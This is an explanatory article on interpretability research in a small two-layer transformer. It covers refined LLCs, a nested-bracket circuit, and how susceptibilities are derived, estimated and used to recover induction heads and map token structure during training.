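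The team later noticed that the code curve for 1:7 rises and peaks several thousand steps before the one for 1:6, so the two heads seem to have formed at different times. To test this, the team ablated one head throughout and tracked the in-context learning score, which falls as the model gets better at using earlier text. With 1:7 ablated, any remaining improvement due to induction must come from 1:6, and the score fell at about the time the code curve for 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 ablated, the score fell at about the time the curve for 1:7 peaked. When the team let the weights of both heads vary together, the peak came at the end of the fall in the ordinary score. LM4 therefore contains at least two separate events.

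Wang and colleagues suggest that code in the training data may have shaped head 1:6. A difference between two measurements on a finished model can't establish that. Testing it would require retraining the model with more or less code and checking whether the head still forms, which the study did not do.

### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to look for a mechanism that nobody had described in this model. A single head can complete many phrases, including some with gaps. Nested brackets are harder because the model must take account of more than one opening mark. If a text opens a parenthesis and then a quotation mark, for example, the quotation mark has to close first. The team reasoned that such patterns might need heads in different layers to work together.

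They also expected any cooperation between layers to appear around LM3, when the two-layer model begins to behave differently from a one-layer model, which has no second layer to pass information to. Up to the end of LM2, the two models behave much alike. The cooperation might also displace some of the simpler phrases that the heads had memorised.

#### Using a one-layer model as the data

To measure how much each head retained about simple phrases, the team trained a one-layer transformer in the same way as the two-layer model and used its predictions in place of real text. The loss was the average KL divergence from the one-layer model's predicted probabilities to the two-layer model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A head scores high on this measure if small changes to its weights would quickly make the two-layer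 model's predictions less like the one-layer model's.

Early in training, these values were close to the ordinary refined LLCs. Around LM3 they began to fall below them for every head, as the team had expected. The values for multigram heads in the second layer continued to rise until LM5 and then declined a little, while those in the first layer began to fall during LM3 and fell much further.

The decline was easy to explain for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which all helped to complete simple phrases at step 8,500 but had other functions by the end of training. It was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads, because ablation showed that they were still mainly involved in completing phrases. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads had stopped completing some simple phrases so that they could pass information to the second layer. They had not predicted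 this role, so their conclusion is an interpretation that needed separate tests.

Those tests would be particularly useful here because the theory doesn't cover how to interpret the estimate away from a minimum of the KL loss. As the two-layer model learns things that the one-layer model can't, its predictions move away from the one-layer model's, and its weights move away from any such minimum. A falling value might therefore reflect lost phrases or the growing distance between the models.

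#### Phrases that changed heads

Some of the evidence comes from repeating the ablation procedure at step 8,500 and comparing the results with those from the end of training. At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", and head 1:0 had no apparent part in it. By the end of training, 1:0 had taken over in these phrases, and 0:0 still predicted "ago" only where it completed a word, as in "Santiago".

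Head 0:7 changed even more. At step 8,500 it helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but none of these were among the cases most affected by ablating it at the end of training. By then, ablating 0:7 did the most damage to many of the same bracket patterns as ablating 1:5, the main bracket head in the second layer. But 0:7's attention is more diffuse, and it does not attend to the opening bracket the way 1:5 does. This is consistent with 0:7 preparing information for 1:5, but does not prove it.

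These individual examples support the view that phrases moved from the first layer to the second, but the team did not report what proportion of all the phrases moved.

#### Testing the connection

The most direct test used path patching, a method that disturbs one route through a model and leaves the others alone. The team wrote artificial sentences that contained either a plain pair of parentheses or a quotation inside parentheses. They then did the following at checkpoints throughout training:

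1. Run the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and record the output of 1:5.
2. Run the intact model on the same sentence, but substitute the recorded output for the normal output of 1:5.

In the second run, the first-layer heads still contribute as usual to everything except head 1:5. If the loss on the closing token rises, it is because 1:5 depends on their output.

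With nested brackets, this substitution began to raise the loss at about the time the data-refined curves had suggested a change of role. With plain parentheses, it raised the loss during LM4 but made little difference by the end of training. The final model therefore seems to use the connection specifically for nesting, and head 1:5 can close an ordinary parenthesis without it. This is much better evidence for a circuit than the refined LLCs alone, because it comes from intervening on a specific route. It does not show which of the five first-layer heads matters most, because the substitution replaced all their outputs together.

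They also calculated K-composition scores, which measure how far the directions that an earlier head writes to overlap with the directions that a later head's keys respond to. The score is

‖M·W‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W‖)

Here the matrix M combines the query and key weights of the later head, W combines the value and output weights of the earlier head, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by ‖M‖ and ‖W‖ prevents a head from getting a high score just by having large weights.

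The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose again in LM4. Over the same period, the scores between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. Each first-layer head's scores with the different second-layer multigram heads rose and fell almost together. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit, and they believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

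The scores rose for all the second-layer multigram heads, not just head 1:5, so they support a general link between the two groups of heads more than a dedicated circuit for brackets. They started rising in LM4, after the first signs of change in the data-refined curves. This timing is compatible with a gradual change of role, but it means the prediction of "around LM3" was imprecise.

In the interview with Filan, Hoogland described the falling first-layer values as the kind of signal that can prompt a search, with ablations and composition scores needed to verify what it means. This seems a fair description of the refined LLC's contribution. It led the team to examine heads they would otherwise have had little reason to suspect, but most of the evidence for the circuit came from other methods.

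The tests of the circuit come from the original training run, so it is unclear how often the same connection forms with other seeds. Wang and colleagues also do not know what the current-token head 0:5 is doing when its connection to the second-layer multigram heads rapidly strengthens towards the end of LM4 and weakens just as rapidly early in LM5.

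## What is a susceptibility, and how is it computed?

A refined LLC describes one head at one checkpoint on one kind of text. A susceptibility estimates how the head would respond if the mix of text changed a little, for example to include more computer code. Someone choosing training data needs to know this too. Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities for language models in 2025, and Elliott and Murfet set out the theory in a primer in May 2026.

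### A magnet in a weak field

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation per unit of applied magnetic field, when the field is weak. Physicists use such responses to learn how a material is organised without inspecting its atoms individually.

Elliott and Murfet demonstrate the idea with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1) and tends to align with its neighbours, but heat keeps flipping spins at random. The magnetisation of a region is the sum of its spins. A weak field on one spin makes that spin point up slightly more often, and the effect spreads to the spins coupled to it.

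A physicist can measure how far the effect spreads without applying the field, by recording whether the spin and the region's magnetisation tend to rise and fall together as the spins flip. Their covariance, the average of their product minus the product of their averages, measures this tendency. By the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, the region's response to a weak field equals this covariance multiplied by the inverse temperature.

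In one simulation, Elliott and Murfet divided the grid into a large region on the left and two smaller ones on the right, with a wall between the smaller two. They chose two probe spins in each region and used 20,000 samples with no field to calculate the covariance of each spin with each region's magnetisation. The covariance was about 25 to 41 for a spin and its own region, but only 0 to 1 for a spin and the region on the other side of the wall. These covariances were enough to work out which regions were connected.

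Baker and colleagues apply the same method to a language model, replacing regions with attention heads and probe spins with tokens, and call the resulting table the response matrix. The grid example shows only that the method can work, since its designers knew where the wall was. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a language model's response matrix reflects its mechanisms.

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

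Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as code. For a number h between 0 and 1, their mixture is

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

With h = 0.01, 99% of the text comes from the training distribution and 1% from the probe. The loss mixes in the same proportions. If L(w) is the loss on the training text and L′(w) the loss on the probe text, the loss on the mixture is L(w) + h · ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

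A different loss gives a different local posterior. As h increases from zero, weight settings that do relatively well on the probe text become more probable. Let φ be an observable, meaning any function of the weights, and let ⟨φ⟩_h be its average over the local posterior for the mixture. The susceptibility of φ to the probe text is

χ = (1/nβ) · (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩_h as h increases from 0)

Dividing by nβ, the multiplier on the loss, simplifies the final formula. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the same definition outside language, with the loss on a dataset as the observable.

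As in the magnet, this rate of change is a covariance, for the following reasons:

1. Mixing in the probe text multiplies the unnormalised probability of each weight setting w by exp(−nβ · h · ΔL(w)). For small h, this is about 1 − nβ · h · ΔL(w).
2. The probabilities must still add up to 1. After rescaling, the probability of w has changed by a factor of about 1 − nβ · h · (ΔL(w) − ⟨ΔL⟩), where ⟨ΔL⟩ is the average of ΔL. Settings with an above-average ΔL lose probability and the others gain it.
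3. The average of φ therefore changes by about −nβ · h · (⟨φ · ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩). The part in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL.
4. Dividing by h and by nβ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Every average in this formula is over the local posterior for the original training text.

Suppose the local posterior contained only two weight settings, A and B, with equal probability. Let φ be 0.2 at A and 0.4 at B, and let ΔL be −0.1 at A and 0.1 at B. The covariance of φ and ΔL is 0.01, so the susceptibility is −0.01. To check this, we can make the shift with nβ = 10 and h = 0.1. The probabilities of A and B become about 0.55 and 0.45, and the average of φ falls from 0.30 to 0.29. Dividing this change by nβ · h, which is 1, gives −0.01 again.

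*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the calculation using a cloud of sampled weight settings. A shift in the data changes how much each sample counts toward the average of φ, and this average moves only if φ correlates with ΔL across the cloud. Researchers can therefore sample once around an existing checkpoint and reuse the samples to calculate the response to many shifts, without retraining the model.

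The calculation gives only the local posterior's response to small shifts in the data. The derivation does not cover a model retrained from scratch on different text, which could end up at very different weights. Only retraining experiments can show whether susceptibilities predict the outcome in that case.

### One head and one token

To study a particular head, Baker and colleagues use how much the training loss L rises when only that head's weights change. If w* is the checkpoint, the observable is L(w) − L(w*), restricted to weights w that match w* outside the head.

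The head's weight-refined LLC is nβ times the average of this rise over the head's local posterior. A susceptibility is therefore closely related to the change in the refined LLC when the data shift. If a head has a negative susceptibility to code, adding code to the data would concentrate the local posterior on settings of the head with lower loss on the original text.

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. It differs from the LLC's actual rate of change because the observable still measures the loss on the original text, whereas a refined LLC for the mixture would measure the loss on the mixture.

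The probe distribution can also consist of one token in one context. Let ℓ(w) be the loss on a token y after a context x. The per-token susceptibility of a head is

χ(x, y) = −Cov(rise in loss for the head, ℓ − L)

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this susceptibility is proportional to the head's response to giving y slightly more weight in the context x. If x is "Zorin Vale opened the door. Zorin", then y could be "Vale". The same token has a separate susceptibility in another context.

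The per-token susceptibilities are enough to calculate the susceptibility to any shift in the data. The loss on a probe text is the average of its token losses, so ΔL is the average of ℓ − L over that text. The observable's covariance with an average is the average of its covariances, so the susceptibility to the probe text is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities. If 60% of the tokens in a text had a susceptibility of −0.01 and the other 40% had one of 0.01, the susceptibility to the whole text would be −0.002. The average over the training text is zero, because mixing the training distribution with itself doesn't change it.

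Baker and colleagues checked this relation on the two-layer test model. They estimated susceptibilities to whole datasets using a mixture that was 10% probe text, without scaling the results up to a full shift. The average of the per-token values should therefore have been ten times the direct estimate. Across all heads and datasets, the correlation was 0.958 and the slope was 9.794. This is good evidence that the two calculations agree, but it doesn't show that either measures a mechanism.

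### An example with one weight

Suppose the whole model is one head with a single weight w, and the checkpoint is at w = 0. Let the overall loss be w²/2, ignoring a constant, and let the local posterior be a bell curve with variance 0.1. With no pull towards the checkpoint, this variance corresponds to nβ = 10.

Suppose a token's loss is a · w + b · w²/2. Here a is the slope of the loss at w = 0, and b measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The overall loss, w²/2, is the average over all tokens, so a averages 0 and b averages 1.

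The observable is w²/2, and ℓ − L is a · w + (b − 1) · w²/2. For a bell curve centred on zero, w and w² have zero covariance, so the slope drops out. The variance of w² is twice the square of the variance of w, or 0.02. The susceptibility is therefore

χ = −(b − 1) · 0.02/4 = −(b − 1) · 0.01/2

| Curvature b | Effect of disturbing the weight on the token's loss, apart from the slope | Susceptibility |
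|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises three times as fast as the overall loss | −0.01 |
| 1 | Rises as fast as the overall loss | 0 |
| 0.5 | Rises half as fast as the overall loss | +0.0025 |
| −1 | Falls as the overall loss rises | +0.01 |

We can check the first row by giving the token with b = 3 an extra 1% of the weight in the data. This makes the loss on the mixture more sharply curved, so the variance of w falls from 0.1 to about 0.098, and the average of w²/2 falls from 0.05 to about 0.049. Dividing the change in this average by nβ · h = 0.1 gives about −0.01.

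The slope has no first-order effect because it only shifts the centre of the bell curve. The overall loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift barely changes it. The example also shows why a susceptibility isn't exactly a rate of change of the LLC. The LLC is 10 × 0.05 = 1/2 for the original text and stays 1/2 for the mixture, because both losses are quadratic. But the susceptibility is −0.01, because it measures the loss on the original text in both cases.

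A real network's loss is not exactly quadratic. If we add a cubic term c · w³/6 to the overall loss, a formula from Elliott and Murfet gives a susceptibility of about −0.005 · (b − 1 − a · c), which now depends on the slope a. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the susceptibility is about +0.005, although the token's curvature is exactly average.

Elliott and Murfet regard the part from the cubic term as the informative part. They take the structured susceptibilities found in language models as direct evidence that this term is not zero. That inference seems too strong, since the table above shows different values for different tokens even though the overall loss is exactly quadratic. Curvature alone could produce patterns in the response matrix if related tokens had similar curvature.

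### Supporting and opposing a continuation

Baker and colleagues use the sign of a per-token susceptibility to interpret what a head does. They first standardise the values, which includes subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

If the standardised value is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. They then say that the head "expresses" the continuation, meaning that it helps predict it. If the value is positive, changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more likely. They then say that the head "suppresses" the continuation, either by lowering its probability directly or by favouring a different token.

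For example, disturbing an induction head should make "Vale" less likely after the second "Zorin" and make the model worse in general, so the head's value for "Vale" should be negative. A head that usually favours common phrases might instead raise the probability of a more ordinary word at that point. Disturbing that head would then make "Vale" more likely, and its value would be positive.

Susceptibilities are relative to the average token, so a positive value does not always mean that the head opposes the token. In the table above, disturbing the weight raises the loss on the token with b = 0.5, so the head helps to predict that token. The token's susceptibility is still positive because the head helps less than it does on average. A large positive value is therefore better evidence of opposition than a small one. In a preliminary investigation, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation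 between susceptibilities and neurons that other researchers had classified as promoting or suppressing tokens by their direct effect on the model's output.

Standardising also removes a factor that comes from the definition of the observable. The observable's average over the full local posterior includes a factor for the probability density of settings in which every weight outside the head has its checkpoint value. Researchers don't calculate this factor, and it differs between heads, so the raw sizes of different heads' susceptibilities aren't comparable. Elliott and Murfet show that because the factor is the same for every token, dividing a head's values by their standard deviation cancels it exactly.

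Standardisation also removes real differences in how strongly the heads respond, so the standardised values show which tokens a head responds to most, but not which head responds most overall.

After standardising the values for each head, Gordon and colleagues also subtract each token's average across the heads. This removes the response that all the heads share, which would otherwise dominate comparisons between tokens. It also changes the meaning of the sign again, since a negative value now means that a head supports the token more than the average head does.

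### Estimating susceptibilities by sampling

For each head, Baker and colleagues use SGLD to draw one set of weight settings in which only that head varies, as they would for a weight-refined LLC. They also draw a set in which all the model's weights vary, as for an ordinary LLC. The estimate for one token is

χ̂ = −mean_head[ (L − L*) · (ℓ − L) ] + mean_head[ L − L* ] · mean_all[ ℓ − L ]

Here L* is the loss at the checkpoint, mean_head is an average over samples in which only the head's weights vary, and mean_all is an average over samples in which all the model's weights vary. The second set of samples is needed because a shift in the data changes the probability of every weight setting, and the rescaling in step 2 of the derivation involves all of them.

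The factor mean_all[ℓ − L] is the same for every head, so the second term adds the same pattern across tokens to each head's susceptibilities, scaled by the head's average rise in loss. Some of the similarity between heads may come from this term and be weak evidence of what the heads do.

The team estimated susceptibilities to whole datasets using four chains of 200 draws with batches of 64 sequences, and per-token values using 100 draws with batches of 16. They set nβ to 30 and the localisation strength γ to 300. All the tokens share the same samples, so adding a token requires only computing its loss at each sampled setting.

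The dataset measurements covered 29 checkpoints and took about 20 hours on ten GPUs. The per-token measurements, at a single checkpoint in each of four training runs, took 50 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 200 GPU hours per model. Most of the computing time grows with the number of heads, since each head needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues report that covering all 384 heads of a model with 1.4 billion parameters cost about $5,000 for one checkpoint.

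One source of error is that the definition uses the loss on the whole data distribution, but researchers have only a finite sample of text. Elliott and Murfet have proved that the estimate converges to the true susceptibility as the sample grows, provided that nβ also grows and β shrinks towards zero. Even without this result, the covariance for a fixed dataset has an exact meaning as the response to raising the weight of one example while slightly lowering the weight of all the others.

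Neither result guarantees that SGLD samples the local posterior accurately. Baker and colleagues name this as their main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood. Successive draws are also correlated, so 100 draws contain less information than 100 independent samples would. In later work on larger models, Gordon and colleagues took 55 to 200 steps between recorded draws and used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight.

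The localisation strength γ lowers LLC estimates, and it affects susceptibilities even more. In the one-weight example with nβ at 30, raising γ from 0 to 300 would reduce the variance from 1/30 to 1/330. The susceptibility depends on the square of the variance, so it would be 121 times smaller. The estimates therefore give relatively little weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, which are the directions that make the LLC differ from an ordinary parameter count.

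### The relation to influence functions

Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older method for estimating how a training example affects a model's predictions. A classical influence function estimates how the trained weights would move if one example counted slightly more in training, and how this movement would change the loss on a second example. The calculation uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This inverse doesn't exist when the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss, and even approximating it takes a lot of computation for a large model.

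*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this calculation with a covariance over the local posterior. The influence of one example on another is −Cov(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are their losses. This is the same covariance as in a susceptibility, up to scaling and centring, but the observable is the loss on an example instead of the rise in loss for a head. The resulting table therefore relates examples to each other instead of to parts of the model. When the Hessian can be inverted, the Bayesian influence function approximately equals the classical one.

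The choice of observable affects what the covariance measures. In the one-weight model, two tokens with slopes a₁ and a₂ and curvatures b₁ and b₂ have a Bayesian influence of −(0.1 · a₁ · a₂ + 0.005 · b₁ · b₂). The slopes usually contribute most to this influence, but they don't affect the head's susceptibility when the overall loss is quadratic. So one example can strongly influence the model's prediction on another but have little effect on a head's susceptibility, or the reverse.

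Kreer and colleagues also tested their covariances by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. The covariances did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method. When the team fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the covariances did worse than EK-FAC, which they attributed to language models being harder to sample. These experiments tested predictions of the loss on particular examples, so they are only indirect evidence about whether covariances can predict changes in a head.

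## What do susceptibilities show about induction heads and other heads?

Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to look for groups of heads in the two-layer test model, without giving the analysis any labels for what the heads do. They used thirteen text collections as probes, nearly all of them subsets of the Pile. The collections include computer code, web pages, Wikipedia articles, court opinions, patents, biomedical papers, mathematics problems, Enron emails and Hacker News discussions. They drew 20,000 tokens at random from each collection and estimated one susceptibility per head for each token in its context. The resulting response matrix has 260,000 rows, one per token, and 16 columns, one per head.

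### Whole collections and single tokens

Token values can help explain why heads respond differently to a whole collection. In an early version of the paper, most heads had a positive susceptibility to code from GitHub at the end of training, but the previous-token head 0:1 had a negative one. About a quarter of the sampled code tokens were single spaces. Their average value was −2.13 for head 0:1 and −1.57 for head 0:0. This difference accounts for about a third of the gap between the two heads' total negative values, so 0:1 stands out on code partly because it responds more strongly to spaces.

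A head's response to a collection of text can be near zero even when its responses to individual tokens are large. All the heads responded weakly to the collection of web pages, which make up about 18% of the Pile. Yet for head 0:0, the positive token values in that collection added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so they almost cancelled. This is a good reason to analyse tokens instead of collections.

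The values also depend on context. For head 0:0, the token "to" in research papers usually has a positive value in an ordinary English sentence and a negative one inside a typesetting command. For the induction head 1:7, a slash on Hacker News tends to have a positive value in a web address and a negative one in an expression like "either/or".

Susceptibilities measure something different from the loss. For head 0:0, ten occurrences of "://" in the Enron emails had susceptibilities between 8.65 and 9.06, while the model's loss on them ranged from 0.01 to 12.

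### Three components in each layer

To find groups of heads, Baker and colleagues standardised each head's values in the response matrix and then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of heads along which the tokens vary most. Each combination, called a principal component (PC), has a weight for every head, called its "loading", and a score for every token.

Suppose there were only two heads, and their values had a correlation of 0.98 across tokens. PC1 would be the average of the two heads, up to scale, and would account for 99% of the variance. PC2 would be the difference between them, and although it would account for only the other 1%, it would be the only component that distinguishes the heads.

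The current version of the paper analyses the eight heads of each layer separately. The first three components account for these shares of the variance:

| Component | First layer | Second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly bracket matching |

PC1 has nearly equal loadings on all the heads. Its share of the variance implies that the average correlation between two heads in the same layer is about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. The heads in a layer therefore respond almost identically on most tokens.

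They share a pattern related to where words begin and end. In an earlier analysis of all sixteen heads together, more than half of the tokens with the most negative PC1 scores were formatting tokens or words that begin with a space. More than half of those with the most positive scores were induction patterns or word parts, which are fragments that often follow the token before them, such as the last piece of "wa/vel/ength".

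If negative values indicate support and positive values indicate opposition, the whole layer supports starting a new word and opposes continuing the current one. Some of the positive values may have a simpler explanation: the embeddings account for much of the model's ability to complete common words, so disturbing any head affects those predictions less than average.

Part of the agreement may also come from the term in the estimation formula that is common to the heads. This term would increase PC1's share of the variance.

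### The induction circuit in PC2

PC2 has strong positive loadings on the two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and the current-token head (0:5) in the first layer, and on the two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) in the second. PCA therefore recovers the heads of the known induction circuit, plus 0:5, from the susceptibilities alone.

The tokens at the two ends of PC2 fit this interpretation. In the analysis of all sixteen heads together, induction patterns dominated one end and word parts the other. PC2's contribution to a head's susceptibility for a token is the head's loading multiplied by the token's score. The induction heads have positive loadings and induction patterns have negative scores, so PC2 makes these heads' susceptibilities for induction patterns more negative, which indicates support. The multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5 have negative loadings, so PC2 makes their susceptibilities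 for the same tokens more positive. For word parts, which have positive scores, both effects are reversed.

This pattern is visible in a patent text that repeats the phrase "Prior Art". The susceptibilities of some heads rise when the phrase recurs, and Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that second-layer multigram heads suppress induction patterns.

However, PC2 describes only differences between heads. Induction patterns are also common at the positive end of PC1, where every head has an above-average value. An induction head may therefore have a positive value for a repeated token, but one smaller than the other heads' values. PC2 is evidence that the induction circuit favours repetition more than the other heads do, but not that each of its heads raises the probability of the repeated token.

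The token comparison is also somewhat ambiguous, because induction patterns and word parts differ in how common the pair is as well as in whether it repeats. Induction patterns exclude pairs that are common in general, while a word part has to be a common continuation. *Embryology of a Language Model*, by an overlapping team, partly addresses this by comparing induction tokens with all other tokens, many of which rarely follow their predecessor. Induction tokens differ from these along PC2 as well.

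#### Four training runs

The strongest evidence for PC2 comes from repeating the analysis on the three additional models that Wang and colleagues had trained with different random seeds. Training assigned the same jobs to different heads in each model, and Wang and colleagues had already identified them by other methods:

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
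|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

In all four models, PC2 had strong positive loadings on these heads. A head's position in the model can't explain this. For example, head 1:0 is a multigram head in the first run and the only induction head in the second, and its PC2 loading changed with its function.

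The usual description of induction does not include the current-token head, and its role in the first model is unclear. *Embryology of a Language Model* defines the induction circuit to include it. Since PC2 groups it with the circuit's other heads in every run, it may well contribute to induction in a way that ablation did not reveal. But PC2 might instead reflect a broader property that these heads share, such as attention concentrated on a single position.

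Analyzing each layer separately also can't show that the heads in the two layers work together. The evidence that they form one circuit comes from earlier work on K-composition and attention patterns. PCA shows that both groups differ from the rest of their layer in a similar way.

### How much weight can PC2 bear?

PC2 accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in one layer and 0.39% in the other, which is an obvious concern. Baker and colleagues reply that PC1 is the same for every head, so anything that distinguishes heads has to be in the remaining components. The example with two heads shows that this is a good answer. PC2 accounts for about 39% of the variance remaining after PC1 in the first layer and 45% in the second. If the seven components after PC1 were equally large, each would account for 14%.

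PC3 stands out much less, with a share only about one and a half times the average for the six components that remain after PC2. Bracket matching explains part of PC3, but the team's interpretation of it deserves much less confidence than their interpretation of PC2.

Small components could also come from random error. To check, the team repeated the analysis with ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each collection. The loadings and the mix of tokens at each end varied little, so the choice of tokens does not explain PC2.

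This check varies the tokens but not the sampled weight settings. All the tokens share these settings, so a sampling error for one head would affect many tokens systematically and could look like a real difference between heads. Even a small error could matter when heads correlate at 0.99. The four training runs are a better safeguard, because each had its own samples and random error would be unlikely to make the induction circuit stand out every time.

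The result also depends on standardising the values, because PCA gives more weight to columns with larger variance. Baker and colleagues standardise so that heads with large susceptibilities do not dominate, and they have little choice because the raw sizes are not comparable between heads. But a different scaling would generally produce different components, so the percentages describe the standardised table and not the model directly.

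#### A circuit that researchers already knew about

Hoogland and colleagues had already found the circuit that PC2 recovered, and Wang and colleagues had used refined LLCs to separate the second layer's induction heads from its multigram heads. In the early version of their paper, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the result was therefore not completely surprising, but they point out that PCA received no information about the heads' functions and that the procedure is more systematic than choosing datasets by hand.

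That is a fair defence of PC2 as a validation test, because there would be little reason to use a method that missed the model's best-known circuit. But knowing about the circuit could still have influenced how the team interpreted PC2, since they chose the token categories, including induction patterns, and decided how to describe each component after seeing its loadings. An unfamiliar mechanism might produce an equally clear component that nobody knew how to name.

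#### The comparison with ablation

Baker and colleagues found a very small correlation between a head's susceptibility to each token and the change in that token's loss after ablating the head by setting its output to zero. They take this to mean that susceptibilities provide information that ablation does not. They also argue that two valid methods should lead to the same conclusions about a head even if their numbers differ. Both methods support the broad division into induction and multigram heads.

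A very small correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects isn't evidence in favour of susceptibilities on its own, since we would also expect one if either measurement had little to do with the head's function. But there are good reasons not to expect a high correlation. Ablation removes all of a head's output, while a susceptibility reflects small changes to its weights. Ablation also isolates a single head, whereas a head's susceptibility for a token mostly reflects what all the heads in its layer have in common, because PC1 dominates the response matrix.

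A more useful test would compare ablation with the head-specific part of each value, for instance after subtracting the average over the other heads, and would focus on heads with a known function. The early version of the paper shows its comparison for heads 0:0 and 1:2, neither of which belongs to the induction circuit, using code and mathematics problems.

### How the claims changed between versions

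The paper has gone through several versions with different analyses, and comparing them shows which results are robust.

One early version applied PCA to the heads' susceptibilities to whole collections, rather than to tokens, at many checkpoints. Each row of the table described one collection at one checkpoint. Three components explained 98% of the variance. The team associated PC2 with the multigram circuit because it had strong negative loadings on heads 1:0 to 1:5, and PC3 with the induction circuit because it had strong negative loadings on 1:6 and 1:7. They were cautious about what the head loadings meant. Mathematics problems, which repeat the same templates, fitted the interpretation of PC3 as induction, but code did not, although it also contains many induction patterns.

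In another early version, the team analysed tokens but put all sixteen heads in one table. PC2 again separated heads 1:0 to 1:5 from the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, but it also had positive loadings throughout the first layer, so it mixed a difference between circuits with a difference between layers. PC3 now separated the two induction heads from each other, with GitHub code at the 1:6 end and Wikipedia at the 1:7 end. On this basis, the team claimed to distinguish two types of induction head as well as the two circuits.

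The current version makes a narrower claim, based on analyzing each layer separately. In that analysis, PC2 separates the induction circuit from the other heads, and PC3 has only a partial interpretation. The paper keeps the analysis over training as a cross-check. In this second analysis, the first three components account for 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance, and PC2 still separates the second layer's multigram heads from its induction heads. The team notes that some agreement is expected, because the susceptibility to a collection is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities.

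Heads 1:6 and 1:7 therefore separated from heads 1:0 to 1:5 with every method, but PC3 changed from reflecting the induction circuit to reflecting a contrast between induction heads, and then partly brackets. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 probably do differ, since Wang and colleagues found the difference in other ways, but PC3 adds little to that evidence.

The measurements also improved. In the early version, the averages of the token values correlated at 0.817 with the direct estimates for whole collections, and the slope was 16 instead of the 10 predicted by theory. The later version of this check came much closer to the prediction.

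### Maps of the model during training

*Embryology of a Language Model*, published in August 2025, follows the same susceptibilities through training. The researchers treated each token's 16 values as a point in 16-dimensional space, then used UMAP to plot the points in two or three dimensions. UMAP is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, so tokens with similar patterns of responses from the heads end up close together. Biologists use it to compare the gene activity of cells in a developing embryo, hence the paper's title.

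The team coloured the tokens by category, such as word starts, word ends, numbers, brackets, spaces and induction patterns, and compared maps from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. UMAP did not use these categories, but most categories occupied distinct regions of the map by the end of training.

The map is long and thin at every checkpoint because the heads mostly respond alike. PC1 runs along its length and PC2 across its width. With all sixteen heads in one table, PC1 accounts for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end, when PC2 accounts for 2.62%.

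At step 900 the categories are still mixed together. During LM2 and LM3, word starts move towards one end of the map and word ends towards the other. In LM4 the map widens, and induction patterns gather along one side, with word ends and common words such as "the", "to" and "and" on the other.

The widening coincides with the formation of the induction circuit. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, PC2's share of the variance among induction tokens increased from 2.3% to 6.4%. This share comes directly from the susceptibilities, so the widening is not an artifact of UMAP. The average susceptibilities to induction patterns were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000, and rapidly after that. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads also started to increase at about step 2,000.

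The paper calls the widening a direct consequence of the circuit's formation. The timing and the loadings of PC2 make this plausible, but this evidence is correlational, and the model also changed in other ways during LM4. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) later tested the connection by reweighting training tokens according to their PC2 scores.

### A structure for spaces

The maps contain a structure that the team had not been looking for, which they named the "spacing fin". By step 9,000, a cluster of spacing tokens, including spaces, tabs and line breaks, had separated from the rest of the map. By step 17,500 it had rejoined the main body at one end, and by the end of training also at a second place, close to the line breaks. The final shape sticks out from the main body.

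The tokens in the fin are spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, as in indented code. Tokens further out along the fin follow longer runs of spacing on average. One token in the sample followed 665 other spacing tokens. Ordinary spaces between words are elsewhere on the map.

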